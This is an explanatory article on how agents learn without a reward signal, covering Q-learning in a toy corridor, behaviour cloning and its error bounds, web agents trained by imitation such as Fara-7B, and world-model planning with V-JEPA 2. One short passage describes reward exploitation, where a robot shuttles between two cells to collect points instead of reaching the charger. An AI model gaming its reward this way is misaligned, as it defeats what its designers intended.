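# Learning to act without a reward signal

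## Reward signals and what it means to learn without one

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses an action, which affects what it observes next. Examples include chess programs, the controllers of walking robots, and language models that edit files and run commands. The standard way to teach an agent is reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The agent receives a number called the reward after it acts, and training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward over time.

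Much research tries to teach agents to act without a reward signal. An agent can copy recorded behaviour, learn to predict what its actions will cause, or practise reaching goals it chooses itself. How well this works is partly an experimental question, but it also depends on definitions, because researchers use "without a reward" for several quite different arrangements.

### The reinforcement learning loop

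At each step $t$ of the loop, the agent is in a state $s_t$, a description of its situation that contains everything relevant to what can happen next. (Real agents often see only part of the state. A robot in a house, for example, may see only one room.) The agent's policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns the state into an action $a_t$. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and it often gives a probability for each action instead of picking one. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$. This setup is formally called a Markov decision process.

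Training aims at the whole stream of rewards, not at the next one. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as the sum of the rewards still to come, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The objective is the return to expect, on average, from following the policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots \right]$$

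The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over the randomness in the environment and in the policy's choices. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no end, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards have an upper limit. It also favours getting rewards sooner. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can read $1-\gamma$ as an assumed chance that the interaction stops at the next step.

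Somebody usually has to write the code that computes the reward, because an environment such as a corridor or a kitchen doesn't produce one. Textbooks describe the reward as coming from the environment as a notational convenience.

### A robot in a corridor

For example, a robot might start in cell 1 of a five-cell corridor. It can move one cell left or right (a left move in cell 1 leaves it where it is), and it should reach a charger in cell 5, where the run ends. To make this a reinforcement learning problem, a designer adds a reward of 1 for entering cell 5 and 0 for every other move. Murphy applies a method called Q-learning to a very similar small world, and the same method works in the corridor with little change.

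Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each pair of cell and action. Each entry estimates the return from taking that action in that cell and acting as well as possible afterwards. All entries start at zero. After each move, the entry for that move shifts toward a target, which is the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the highest entry for the cell where the robot landed. To keep the arithmetic simple, the entry here moves all the way to the target, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

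Suppose that on its first run the robot, choosing at random, goes right, left, right, right, right, right. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The one mistake, the left move, earned exactly what four of the five correct moves earned, which is nothing. Only one entry in the table changes: moving right from cell 4 is now worth 1. If the next runs happen to go straight to the charger, the estimates for moving right develop like this:

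| After run | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The robot has to reach the charger four times before its first move has a nonzero value in the table. The 0.729 is $0.9^3$, the return of the shortest route. A left move from cell 2 leads back to cell 1, so its target is now 0.66, and a policy that picks the largest entry goes right everywhere. At $\gamma = 0$, every entry stays at zero except the one for the move into the charger. At $\gamma = 1$, all entries, including those for left moves, reach 1 after enough exploration because the robot can always get to the charger eventually, so the table no longer favors shorter routes.

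All of this depends on the robot reaching the charger once by chance. With random moves, that takes an average of 20 steps in a corridor of five cells and 9,900 in a corridor of 100. This is the problem of sparse reward, where almost every action returns the same zero.

### Reward and loss

Now suppose that a person steers the robot to the charger by hand and records four pairs: cell 1 and right, cell 2 and right, and so on. A program can learn from these pairs without any reward, by making a loss smaller. A loss is a measure of error, in this case the gap between the policy's output and the recorded action. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), a paper on training language-model agents, gives the usual formula for learning by imitation:

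$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, $N$ for the number of recorded pairs, and $a_i$ for the demonstrator's action in state $s_i$. An untrained policy that gives each direction a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 per pair, or 2.77 over the four. Training it to give "right" a probability of 0.9 in every cell lowers the total to 0.42, and the robot does not need to move during training.

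A loss on recorded data specifies the correct output, which in cell 3 is "right", but a reward measures only how good the agent's own action was. A zero for going left in cell 3 doesn't show whether going right would have done better, and a reward of 0.7 doesn't show whether 0.8 was available. A reward learner must therefore try different actions. A learner that only copies an expert doesn't need to explore, but it also gets no chance to, and *Agent Learning via Early Experience* points out that it never observes what follows from the actions the expert did not take.

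Human teachers use both kinds of signal. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) distinguishes evaluative feedback, which may be a number between −1 and 1, "Good!" or "wrong", from corrective feedback, which specifies the action the agent should have taken. In the corridor the difference hardly matters, because "wrong" leaves only one other direction. It matters more for a language model that picks each word fragment from tens of thousands of candidates, because "wrong" rules out only one of them.

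Reinforcement learning can use losses too. When the table grows too large and a neural network replaces it, Q-learning trains the network to minimize a loss, the squared difference between its estimate and the target described above. Since methods with and without rewards can both use a loss, telling them apart requires looking at the target, which is either a recorded action or a reward combined with the network's own estimates.

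### Why people look for alternatives

Reward functions are hard to write, though the one for the corridor takes only one line of code. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each success of classical reinforcement learning rests on heavy engineering for one particular domain, including a reward function that closely captures the behaviour people intend. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), a paper about agents that take their tasks in a formal language, avoids hand-written rewards, arguing that they become harder to specify as tasks and environments grow more complex.

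*Agent Learning via Early Experience* describes many settings for language agents as having no verifiable reward, or only a rare one at the end of a long sequence of steps. For example, a website may show the same confirmation page whether or not an agent filled in the form correctly. Where a program can check the result, as with code that must pass its tests, the check can serve as the reward. Otherwise, developers may train a second model to judge the agent's attempts and use its judgments as the reward, though this model can be wrong. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys systems of both types.

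Even training with a reliable check can leave most of an agent's experience unused. *ECHO* (2026) concerns agents that work in a computer terminal, where a verifier declares success or failure only at the end. With Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, often fewer than 15% of attempts solved the task. The usual training method in that setting scores several attempts at the same task against one another, so the model learns nothing from the reward when they all fail. The terminal also returns output after every command, but the reward doesn't use it.

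Agents can also exploit rewards. If the robot gets a point for each move to the right, it earns more points by moving back and forth between cells 3 and 4 than by reaching its destination.

### What "without a reward" can mean

Methods described as learning without rewards may still use a reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Rewards* (Zhang, 2026) outlines a research programme that starts with exploration driven by intrinsic rewards, which are numbers the agent's own software calculates from its experience, for instance for reaching unfamiliar states. Murphy also classes such drives as "reward-free RL". These methods lack a score for an outside task, but they still train the agent to increase a number it receives.

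The narrowest question about a learning method is whether its training uses a reward number, and this is usually the easiest to answer. Q-learning in the corridor uses one, as does a robot that earns points for novelty, but copying the four recorded moves does not. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* is a borderline case. Its agent practises in an environment without rewards and receives only a formal statement of the task. The method is still reinforcement learning, though, so some score derived from that statement has to replace the reward.

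An agent that learns without a reward signal can still be shaped by evaluation, meaning any judgement of better or worse. The robot that copied a recorded drive received no score, but someone decided that the drive should end at the charger and would have discarded a recording that ended at the wrong wall. That choice of data is a judgement, and the robot's policy depends entirely on it.

The same human preferences can be used to train a policy with or without a reward signal. Suppose a person watches a robot's runs in pairs and marks the better one in each pair. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts feedback by whether it evaluates, instructs or describes, and by whether it is absolute or relative; a preference between two runs is a relative evaluation. A developer can infer a reward function from many such preferences, as *Reinforcement learning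 with human advice* describes, and then run ordinary reinforcement learning on it. Or the developer can skip the reward and train the policy directly on the contrast between better and worse attempts, using a preference-based objective such as direct preference optimisation, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* lists among the current options.

A goal can also be turned into a reward. Murphy defines the reward in a goal-conditioned problem as 1 when the agent's state matches the goal and 0 otherwise. A person who only names a goal, such as "cell 5", has therefore supplied an evaluation, and converting it to a reward takes very little code.

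Whether a finished agent can be described as maximising something is a separate question from how it was trained. The Q-learner and the copier both end up going right in every cell, so an observer in the corridor could not tell which of them had ever received a reward. Both fit the description "maximises the discounted chance of reaching the charger", but they also fit "maximises the number of the cell it stands in" and "maximises moves to the right". A broken robot that always turns left maximises moves to the left, and if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal. Because any behaviour fits some such description, the fact that an agent fits one is almost uninformative. Claims such as the reward hypothesis, that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single signal, therefore need a stricter reading to be interesting. A robot that never received a reward can still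 learn from carefully chosen data to behave exactly like a reward maximiser.

### What counts as acting usefully

Here, an agent acts usefully when it achieves what a person wants at a measurable rate. For the corridor, one could measure the share of runs in which the robot reaches the charger within eight moves. The always-right policy scores 100%. A robot that moves at random scores 25%, so a score of 30% is only slightly better than chance. The success rate in *ECHO*, often under 15%, is the same type of measure, except that a verifier determines whether a run succeeded.

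An agent can learn something and still not meet this standard. A robot can learn by wandering to predict perfectly which cell each move leads to, but if it keeps choosing moves at random, it will still score 25%. The same applies to a robot that has learned to visit all five cells equally often. What each robot has learned might help it act usefully later, and a large part of the purpose of experiments on reward-free training is to establish how much more it would need, such as a stated goal, a few demonstrations, or a reward after all.

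Measuring success requires someone to define it, so some evaluation always remains. A measurement made only after training has no effect on the agent, but developers rarely test just once. A researcher who trains twenty copying robots with different settings, tests them all in the corridor and keeps the best one is using the score to select a robot, although none of the twenty received a reward.

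## Copying demonstrations

The corridor robot learned from four recorded moves by behaviour cloning, which trains a policy $\pi_\theta$ to predict a demonstrator's actions. The loss for one recorded state-action pair $(s, a)$ is $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$.

One can follow that training by hand with a policy that keeps one adjustable number $z$ for each cell and goes right with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is one half at $z = 0$. The slope of the loss for the recorded action "right" is $-(1-p)$, so a training step of size 1 adds $1-p$ to $z$. The first step raises $p$ from 0.50 to 0.62, the second raises it to 0.71, and the tenth takes it past 0.9. Unlike in Q-learning, all four cells improve at the same pace, because each has its own recorded action.

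At $p = 0.9$ the robot goes left once in ten moves, but it reaches the charger within eight moves in 97.5% of runs. Each wrong move adds at most two moves to the run, one to make it and one to undo it.

Minimising the loss also copies the demonstrator's mistakes, at the rate the demonstrator makes them, because the loss doesn't depend on whether a move was wise. Suppose a careless driver in cell 3 goes right eight times and left twice. The loss for that cell is smallest at $p = 0.8$, where it is 5.00. It rises to 5.45 at 0.9 and is infinite at 1, because the policy would then give the left moves zero probability. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, a survey of imitation methods, state more generally that behaviour cloning minimises the KL divergence between expert and policy, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

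### How small errors grow

In many tasks, unlike in the corridor, an agent can't recover from a mistake. If every left move dropped the robot through a trapdoor, the same policy with $p = 0.9$ would reach the charger in only 66% of runs ($0.9^4$).

A policy cloned from demonstrations can fail in situations they don't cover. A program that has learned to steer from recordings of a careful driver will eventually drift a little toward the kerb. The careful driver never drifted, so the camera image is now unlike any in the recordings, and the program's output is more or less arbitrary. This makes the next error more likely than the first. Burnwal and colleagues call cloned policies "very fragile" for this reason, and add that enough demonstrations can cure the problem but cost a lot to collect.

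Over a task of $H$ steps, a policy that has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and never recovers spends an average of $\sum_{t=1}^{H}(1 - 0.99^t)$ steps off course. If something corrects each slip immediately, the average falls to $0.01 \times H$.

| Steps in the task | Steps off course, no recovery | Steps off course, each slip corrected at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
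| 50 | 10.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 1.0 |

Doubling the task from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the number of steps the robot spends off course. The growth slows for longer tasks only because the robot can't be off course for more steps than the task has.

In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on how far a policy that copies an expert can fall short of that expert. As restated in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), if the policy errs with average probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert encounters, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then over $H$ steps it falls short by at most an amount of order $\epsilon H^2$. Ross and Bagnell also found a three-state environment in which the shortfall does grow with the square of $H$.

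The best-known remedy is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues published in 2011. The learner runs its current policy, mistakes included. An expert then labels each state the learner visited with the action they would have taken there, but gives no reward. The learner adds these state-action pairs to its training data and retrains the policy on the full set. After a few rounds, the data cover the states the learner actually reaches.

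With DAgger the shortfall is of order $\mu \epsilon H$, where $\mu$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the shortfall if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When every move in the corridor carries a penalty of 1, $\mu$ is 2 whatever the corridor's length, so the shortfall grows only in proportion to the length. With trapdoors, $\mu$ is as large as the whole remaining task, and DAgger gains nothing. DAgger also needs an expert who stays available throughout training, which is often too expensive.

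### Whether long tasks are harder to copy

Foster and colleagues show that much of the gap between plain cloning and learning from an expert who can be queried came from earlier proofs counting errors one step at a time. For more than a decade, the standard lesson had been that cloning's error grows quadratically with the length of the task, and that only access to such an expert can prevent this.

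Their proof instead considers the chance that a whole run contains any disagreement at all between copy and expert. Until the first disagreement the two runs are identical, so this chance is the same whether one follows the expert and checks the copy or the other way round. The troublesome shift from the expert's situations to the learner's drops out of the calculation. A run without disagreement loses nothing, and a run with one loses at most $R$, the largest total reward a run can earn. (The reward appears only in the analysis; the learner never sees it.) Training on the logarithmic loss pushes the chance of a disagreement down in proportion to the number of demonstrations $n$, which gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

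$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $\pi^{*}$ is the expert, $\hat{\pi}$ is the copy, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length $H$ does not appear in the bound. For the corridor, with 16 possible policies, a reward of 1 for arriving and 95% confidence, the bound guarantees a success rate within 0.1 of the expert's after 517 demonstrations. One demonstration is actually enough, so the bound is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for calculating how many demonstrations are needed.

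This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which takes $\epsilon$ as given. If training caps the chance of a disagreement at 10% per run, the error rate on a 100-step task can be at most about 0.1% per step, so the bound multiplies the square of the length by a much smaller $\epsilon$.

The result holds only under several conditions. The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly. It must also use the same parameters at every step, as neural networks normally do, because learning a separate policy for each step brings back a factor of $H$. If the total reward grows with the length of the task, the shortfall grows in proportion to the length, not its square. The expert must also be deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same state. If the expert's actions vary, the shortfall shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations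 needed grows with $H^2$. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the set of policies, no method can do better in general, even if it can ask the expert what to do. They also construct cases in which asking the expert helps a great deal, though they acknowledge that these are somewhat contrived.

In their experiments, longer runs did not hurt the copy's performance in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure walks, or in the Atari game Beamrider. A third task, closing nested brackets in the right order, did get harder with length, which they attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complicated expert. The set-up was favourable because each copy had the same network architecture as its expert and so could represent the expert's behaviour. The Walker2d expert was itself trained with half a million steps of reinforcement learning, so its copy still depended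 indirectly on reward.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reach an almost opposite conclusion for machines whose actions are quantities, such as a steering angle or the torque at a joint. They chose conditions that look harmless, with a smooth, deterministic expert and a stable machine. The effect of any push fades exponentially, both when the machine runs by itself and when the expert controls it. Even so, in some of these problems every smooth, deterministic copy has an error in use of at least about $1.05^H$ times its error on the recordings, where $H$ is the number of steps, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the copy is. That factor is 11 after 50 steps and 131 after 100.

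The proof uses two imaginary machines, each with its own expert. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which machine it has, and the controller that steadies one machine destabilises the other. Sending no control signal would keep either machine stable, but that isn't what the expert does. Any policy close enough to the expert on the recordings will make one of the two machines amplify small errors. Recording rewards along with the demonstrations wouldn't help, because the theorem also covers offline reinforcement learning, which trains on recorded data with rewards and no further practice. If the learner knew how the machine responds, it could restrict itself to controllers that keep the machine stable.

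Both theorems can be true because they measure agreement differently. Foster and colleagues' theorem requires the copy to choose exactly the expert's action most of the time, which is realistic when the choice is between left and right or among 50,000 word fragments. But if an expert steers by 12.30 degrees and the copy by 12.31, they disagree, and this will happen at practically every step. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is then 1, so the bound doesn't rule out total failure. Simchowitz and colleagues make this precise with a simple class of functions that a learner can approximate to within $1/n$ from $n$ examples while still missing the exact value every time. Rounding the angles to whole degrees makes exact agreement possible again, but the rounding error can grow exponentially. Walker2d also has continuous actions but showed no such growth, which is consistent with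 a theorem about the worst case.

Action chunking and diffusion policies can avoid exponential growth in errors. In action chunking, the policy commits to several actions before it observes again. A diffusion policy produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. Both are popular in robotics, usually because human demonstrators solve a task in several different ways, but Simchowitz and colleagues show that they can help even when the expert has only one way. On a system built to be difficult, ordinary cloning did badly, a diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved on that. Sending random control signals, or none, beat all the learned policies in the long run because the system settles by itself. Ordinary cloning is enough when the demonstrations spread widely enough over the possible situations. If a system is unstable when left alone, demonstrations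 without that spread can leave any method with exponential errors.

### Language models as imitators

Language models are on the easier side of this divide because text consists of discrete pieces. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or fragment of a word. The environment only appends the token. The demonstrators are the people whose writing is in the training data, and the loss is the behaviour cloning loss, summed over tokens. Foster and colleagues note that this loss forms the basis of this kind of language modelling. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 per token, and one that gives the recorded token a probability of a quarter has a loss of 1.4.

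The guarantees for discrete actions carry over only partly to next-token prediction. A language model does use the same parameters at every position, but people continue the same sentence in different ways, which is the harder case of an expert who varies. Nobody can show that a network can represent all human writing exactly, either. Next-token prediction does clearly have an enormous supply of demonstrations that nobody had to commission.

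The web gives a model billions of pages of text to imitate but almost no records of how people use those pages, such as where they clicked, what they typed and how they recovered after opening the wrong menu. Developers therefore add a second round of imitation, called supervised fine-tuning, in which they take a model that has already learned from text and train it on transcripts of an agent at work. The loss stays the same, and an action such as a click at a certain point on the screen is represented as a short string of tokens.

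### An agent trained by imitation alone

Copying demonstrations can teach a model to operate a web browser. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft model with 7 billion parameters that receives screenshots and outputs a short piece of reasoning followed by one action, such as a click, a scroll or some typing. Microsoft trained it on these tasks using only supervised fine-tuning.

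Programs made the demonstrations, because paying people to do it would have been slow and expensive. Most of the tasks started from web addresses. For about 28% of them, a language model took a page of a chosen type, such as a cinema listing, and wrote a task a visitor might have, such as booking two tickets. Another 67% came from an agent that browsed randomly chosen sites and refined a task as it went, and most of the rest were variations on existing tasks. The developers required tasks to be specific, achievable without a login and possible to check. Without these rules, up to 29% of the proposals were unusable, including some that required the agent to make a phone call.

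A team of two agents then attempted each task. The Orchestrator planned and supervised, and the WebSurfer operated the browser. After every action, the Orchestrator compared the screenshots from before and after to see whether the action had worked, whether the team was repeating itself and whether the next step would be hard to undo. The team had to stop at such a "critical point", for instance just before a purchase. Most attempts failed. Only 3% of the flight-booking attempts passed all checks, or 11% when a commercial service hosted the browser sessions.

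Three more language-model judges decided which attempts to keep. One compared the actions and final answer with the task, one scored each attempt against a list of criteria and required more than 80%, and one checked the answer against the screenshots to catch invented facts. Selecting attempts by outcome adds an evaluation to a method that has no reward, as a later section discusses.

The judges agreed with people in 83.3% of cases. Their false positive rate was 16.7%, and they wrongly rejected 18.4% (the false negative rate). These errors affect the data for hard tasks more than the data for easy ones. Suppose the false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the judges pass. If half of the completed attempts at a task succeed, about 17% of those that pass are failures. If only one in ten succeeds, 65% of those that pass are failures. Awadallah and colleagues give only average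 rates, so it is unclear how much of the data for the hardest tasks shows the model incorrect ways to do them.

The remaining 145,603 runs contained about a million steps, an average of 6.9 per run, and cost roughly $1 each. The WebSurfer worked from a list of the elements on each page, but the student model receives only screenshots, so the developers converted the WebSurfer's choices into screen coordinates. The demonstrations omit the Orchestrator, although the WebSurfer's written reasoning preserves some of its advice. Extra material, such as examples of locating buttons and refusing harmful requests, brought the training set to 1.8 million examples.

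On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, Fara-7B succeeded in 73.5% of cases, compared with 66.4% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which is built on the same base model, and 70.9% for OpenAI's computer-use-preview. But a language model judged these results, and when the company Browserbase had people check Fara-7B's runs on the same set of tasks, the success rate was 62%. On three harder sets, Fara-7B's automatic scores were 34.1%, 26.2% and 38.4%. These success rates are useful for a small model that costs 2.5 cents per task, but too low to trust it with an unsupervised purchase.

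The 2026 successor, *Fara1.5* by Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, kept the method and improved nearly everything that goes into it. The demonstrations now came from a single strong teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and had to pass checks for correctness, for wasted actions and for asking the user when necessary. The developers sometimes restricted what the teacher could do. For example, GPT-5.4 can skip much of a website by composing a complicated web address, but they forbade this because a small model would not learn to do it. The scores below were all graded automatically, and the second benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 sites.

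| System | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 34.1% |
| Fara1.5, 4 billion parameters | 80.8% | 57.3% |
| Fara1.5, 9 billion parameters | 86.6% | 63.4% |
| Fara1.5, 27 billion parameters | 88.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.4, the teacher of Fara1.5 | 93.4% | 83.4% |

Even the smallest new model beats Fara-7B, but the base model, the teacher and the data all changed, so the table can't show which change caused the improvement. The three new models differ only in size. The older teacher team scored 67% on Online-Mind2Web, so Fara-7B reached about half of its teacher's success rate there and the largest Fara1.5 reached 87%.

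Imitation still depends heavily on what the demonstrations cover. Fara-7B had no examples of what to do after a critical point, because its teachers always stopped there. For Fara1.5, the developers built six mock services, including an e-mail client and a calendar, where an agent can send a message or delete an appointment without harm. Fara-7B succeeded on 18.8% of new tasks in these services, the 9-billion-parameter Fara1.5 on 71.8%, and GPT-5.4 on 79.4%. Skills learned on replicas also carried over to real sites to some extent. A model trained on replicas of four well-known websites scored 83.4% on the originals, compared with 73.4% for one trained on a little data from elsewhere.

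### Demonstrations without actions

Plain videos of people doing things are far more common than recordings that include sensor data. A video shows a sequence of states but not the actions. For the corridor, it would show only the cells visited, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The cloning loss can't use this list because there are no recorded actions to compare with.

The usual solution is to infer the missing actions. The robot first moves around at random and records what each action does, for example that "right" took it from cell 2 to cell 3. From these records it learns an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action taken between two successive states. The model labels the video with actions, and the robot learns to imitate the labelled video through ordinary behaviour cloning. This requires no reward, but the robot must practise in the environment, and its records must cover the relevant moves.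 If it has never reached cell 4, it has no example of the step from there to the charger.

*Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues, 2026) points to another weakness of labelling, which is that it assumes each change of state has only one possible cause. If the robot could also hop one cell to the right, the recording would not show whether the demonstrator had stepped or hopped, and the labels would be skewed towards one for no good reason.

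UfO, a method from Gavenski and colleagues, does not need labels for the demonstrator's actions. The policy proposes an action for each state in the recording, a second network predicts the state that action would lead to, and training adjusts the policy until the prediction matches the demonstrator's next state. The second network learns from the agent's own moves. In a short final stage, a third network learns to distinguish the agent's runs from the demonstrator's, and the policy trains to make them indistinguishable. Gavenski and colleagues report that UfO outperforms the demonstrator in five standard test environments, even though the training aims only to match the demonstrator. These environments are small, and their recordings list the agent's exact state, which a film of somebody cooking would not.

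In real video, the demonstrator often has a different body from the robot. A slow robot can't repeat the movements of a fast one, and a gripper can't copy finger movements. Burnwal and colleagues describe methods for robots with different dynamics, in which the robot learns to visit each state as often as the demonstrator does, regardless of order or speed. If the camera films from across the room, the robot must also work out which of its own states corresponds to the picture. Some methods require extra recordings of both bodies to work out how they correspond.

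In *Value from Observations*, Bloesch, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2025) combine expert recordings that lack actions with data that the agent may have collected itself, possibly while performing badly. They label every step in the expert's recordings 1 and every step in the agent's own data 0. From these labels they estimate how likely each state is to lead to states the expert visits. They then train the policy to copy the agent's own actions, giving more weight to those that led to better states than expected. The agent receives no score for the task, but the 1s and 0s serve as a reward, so the method is a form of reinforcement learning and only partly belongs in this section. Bloesch and colleagues don't expect the agent to outperform the expert, since the expert's recordings are its only source of information about what counts as good.

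### Whether a copy can beat its teacher

A copy can outperform the driver it learned from. In the corridor, a careless driver who mistakenly goes left one time in five reaches the charger within eight moves in 86% of runs. A perfect clone that chooses at random with the same probabilities also succeeds in 86% of runs. If the clone instead always takes its most probable action, it goes right every time and succeeds in 100% of runs, because the driver's mistakes were a minority in every cell.

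Edwin Zhang and colleagues studied this effect in chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained a language model on games between people rated below a certain level, to predict the next move and not to win. They then varied the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities used to choose each move. At temperature $T$, each probability is raised to the power $1/T$ and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. If 40% of the players find the best move in a position and 10% choose each of six weaker ones, the model plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% of the time at 0.5, and almost always near zero. At low temperature, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 played better than anyone in their training data.

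The effect occurs only if the demonstrators' most common choice is better than the best demonstrator's play. This can happen when they make different mistakes. If 60% of the players make the same mistake, a model sampled at a low temperature will make it every time. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in that data.

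Awadallah and colleagues call GPT-5.4's score an upper bound for Fara1.5, which is too strong as a general rule. The chess result is one reason. Another is that their checks discard most of the teacher's failures, so the student learns mostly from GPT-5.4's successes and could in principle fail less often. But a single teacher tends to repeat its mistakes, so averaging removes fewer of them, and the largest Fara1.5 still trails GPT-5.4 by 11 points on Online-Mind2Web.

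## Predicting consequences and planning toward a goal

The corridor robot wanders and learns to predict where each move leads. A person still has to name a destination, and a program has to search for moves that the robot predicts will lead there.

Researchers call such a predictor a world model. In the corridor it is a table with eight entries, one for each direction in cells 1 to 4. For example, the entry for "cell 2, right" is cell 3. Training scores only whether the predicted cell matches the cell the robot reached. The move into the charger counts the same as a bump against the left wall, so even a perfect table doesn't indicate which cells are preferable.

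### Planning in the corridor

Suppose the robot is in cell 2, a person names cell 5 as the goal, and the planner looks three moves ahead. The table gives the final cell for each of the eight possible sequences (R for right, L for left). The planner compares each final cell with the goal.

| Moves | Predicted final cell | Distance to cell 5 |
|---|---|---|
| RRR | 5 | 0 |
| RRL, RLR or LRR | 3 | 2 |
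| LLR | 2 | 3 |
| RLL, LRL or LLL | 1 | 4 |

The robot makes the first move of the best sequence, checks where it is, and plans again from there. Engineers call this model predictive control. It lets the robot handle surprises. If a wheel slips and the robot stays in cell 2, the next plan starts from cell 2.

If the person names cell 1 instead, the robot can use the same table to go left, with no further training. Q-learning can't do this because its table stores values for reaching one particular charger. A new destination would need new rewards and new runs.

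There are soon too many sequences to check them all. With two choices per move, there are about a million sequences of 20 moves, and a robot arm that can move any distance in any direction has infinitely many. The cross-entropy method instead draws a batch of plans at random, keeps the ones with the lowest cost, shifts its sampling probabilities toward them, and repeats.

Suppose each of the three moves starts with a 50% chance of being "right", and the first batch happens to contain each of the eight sequences once. The best four are RRR and the three sequences with a single left move. Each move is "right" in three of those four, so its probability of being "right" rises to 75%. The chance of drawing RRR rises from 12.5% to 42%, and then to about 85% after another round that keeps the better half.

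### From internet video to a robot arm

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Meta that plans this way with a real robot arm. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a type of network that predicts a numerical description of an image rather than the image itself.

The first stage of training used more than a million hours of internet video, without labels or actions. An encoder network turned each image into a grid of numbers, called features. Parts of each clip were hidden, and a second network had to predict the features of the hidden parts from the visible parts. Predicting pixels would have required the networks to model unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

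An encoder can satisfy this objective by giving the same numbers for every image, which makes every prediction correct but the features useless. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, Assran and colleagues took the prediction targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder and did not let training adjust the targets to fit the predictions.

In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people had steered by remote control. Each action is seven numbers that give the changes in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The predictor takes the features of the current image, the arm's pose and an action, and predicts the features of the image a quarter of a second later. The loss combines the error one step ahead with the error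 two steps ahead, where the predictor has to build on its own first prediction.

The recordings included failed attempts that were not labelled as failures. A policy trained by behaviour cloning would learn to repeat them, but they are good training data for a predictor, because a recording of a gripper closing beside a cup shows what that action does.

To use the system, a person supplies a photograph of the desired outcome. The encoder converts the current camera image and the photograph into features $z_k$ and $z_g$, and the planner looks for the $T$ actions with the lowest cost:

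$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{a}_{1:T};\, z_k, s_k, z_g) = \lVert P(\hat{a}_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here $s_k$ is the arm's current pose, $P$ gives the predicted features after the actions $\hat{a}_1$ to $\hat{a}_T$, and the double bars mean the sum of absolute differences over all the numbers in the grid. In the corridor, the grid is just one number, the cell number, and the cost of RRR from cell 2 is $|5-5| = 0$.

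Because the actions are continuous, the cross-entropy method samples each number from a bell curve. After every round it resets the centre and width of each curve to match the best samples, and at the end it returns the centres as the plan. The arm then carries out the first action and the search starts again. Assran and colleagues limited each action to about 13 cm, since large movements were rare in the training data.

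### The robot trials

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two labs that do not appear in the training data, with one ordinary camera and no further training. One baseline was Octo, a policy that other researchers had pretrained on over a million robot recordings. Assran and colleagues trained Octo further by behaviour cloning, also with goal images. Each figure below averages ten trials in each lab.

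| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

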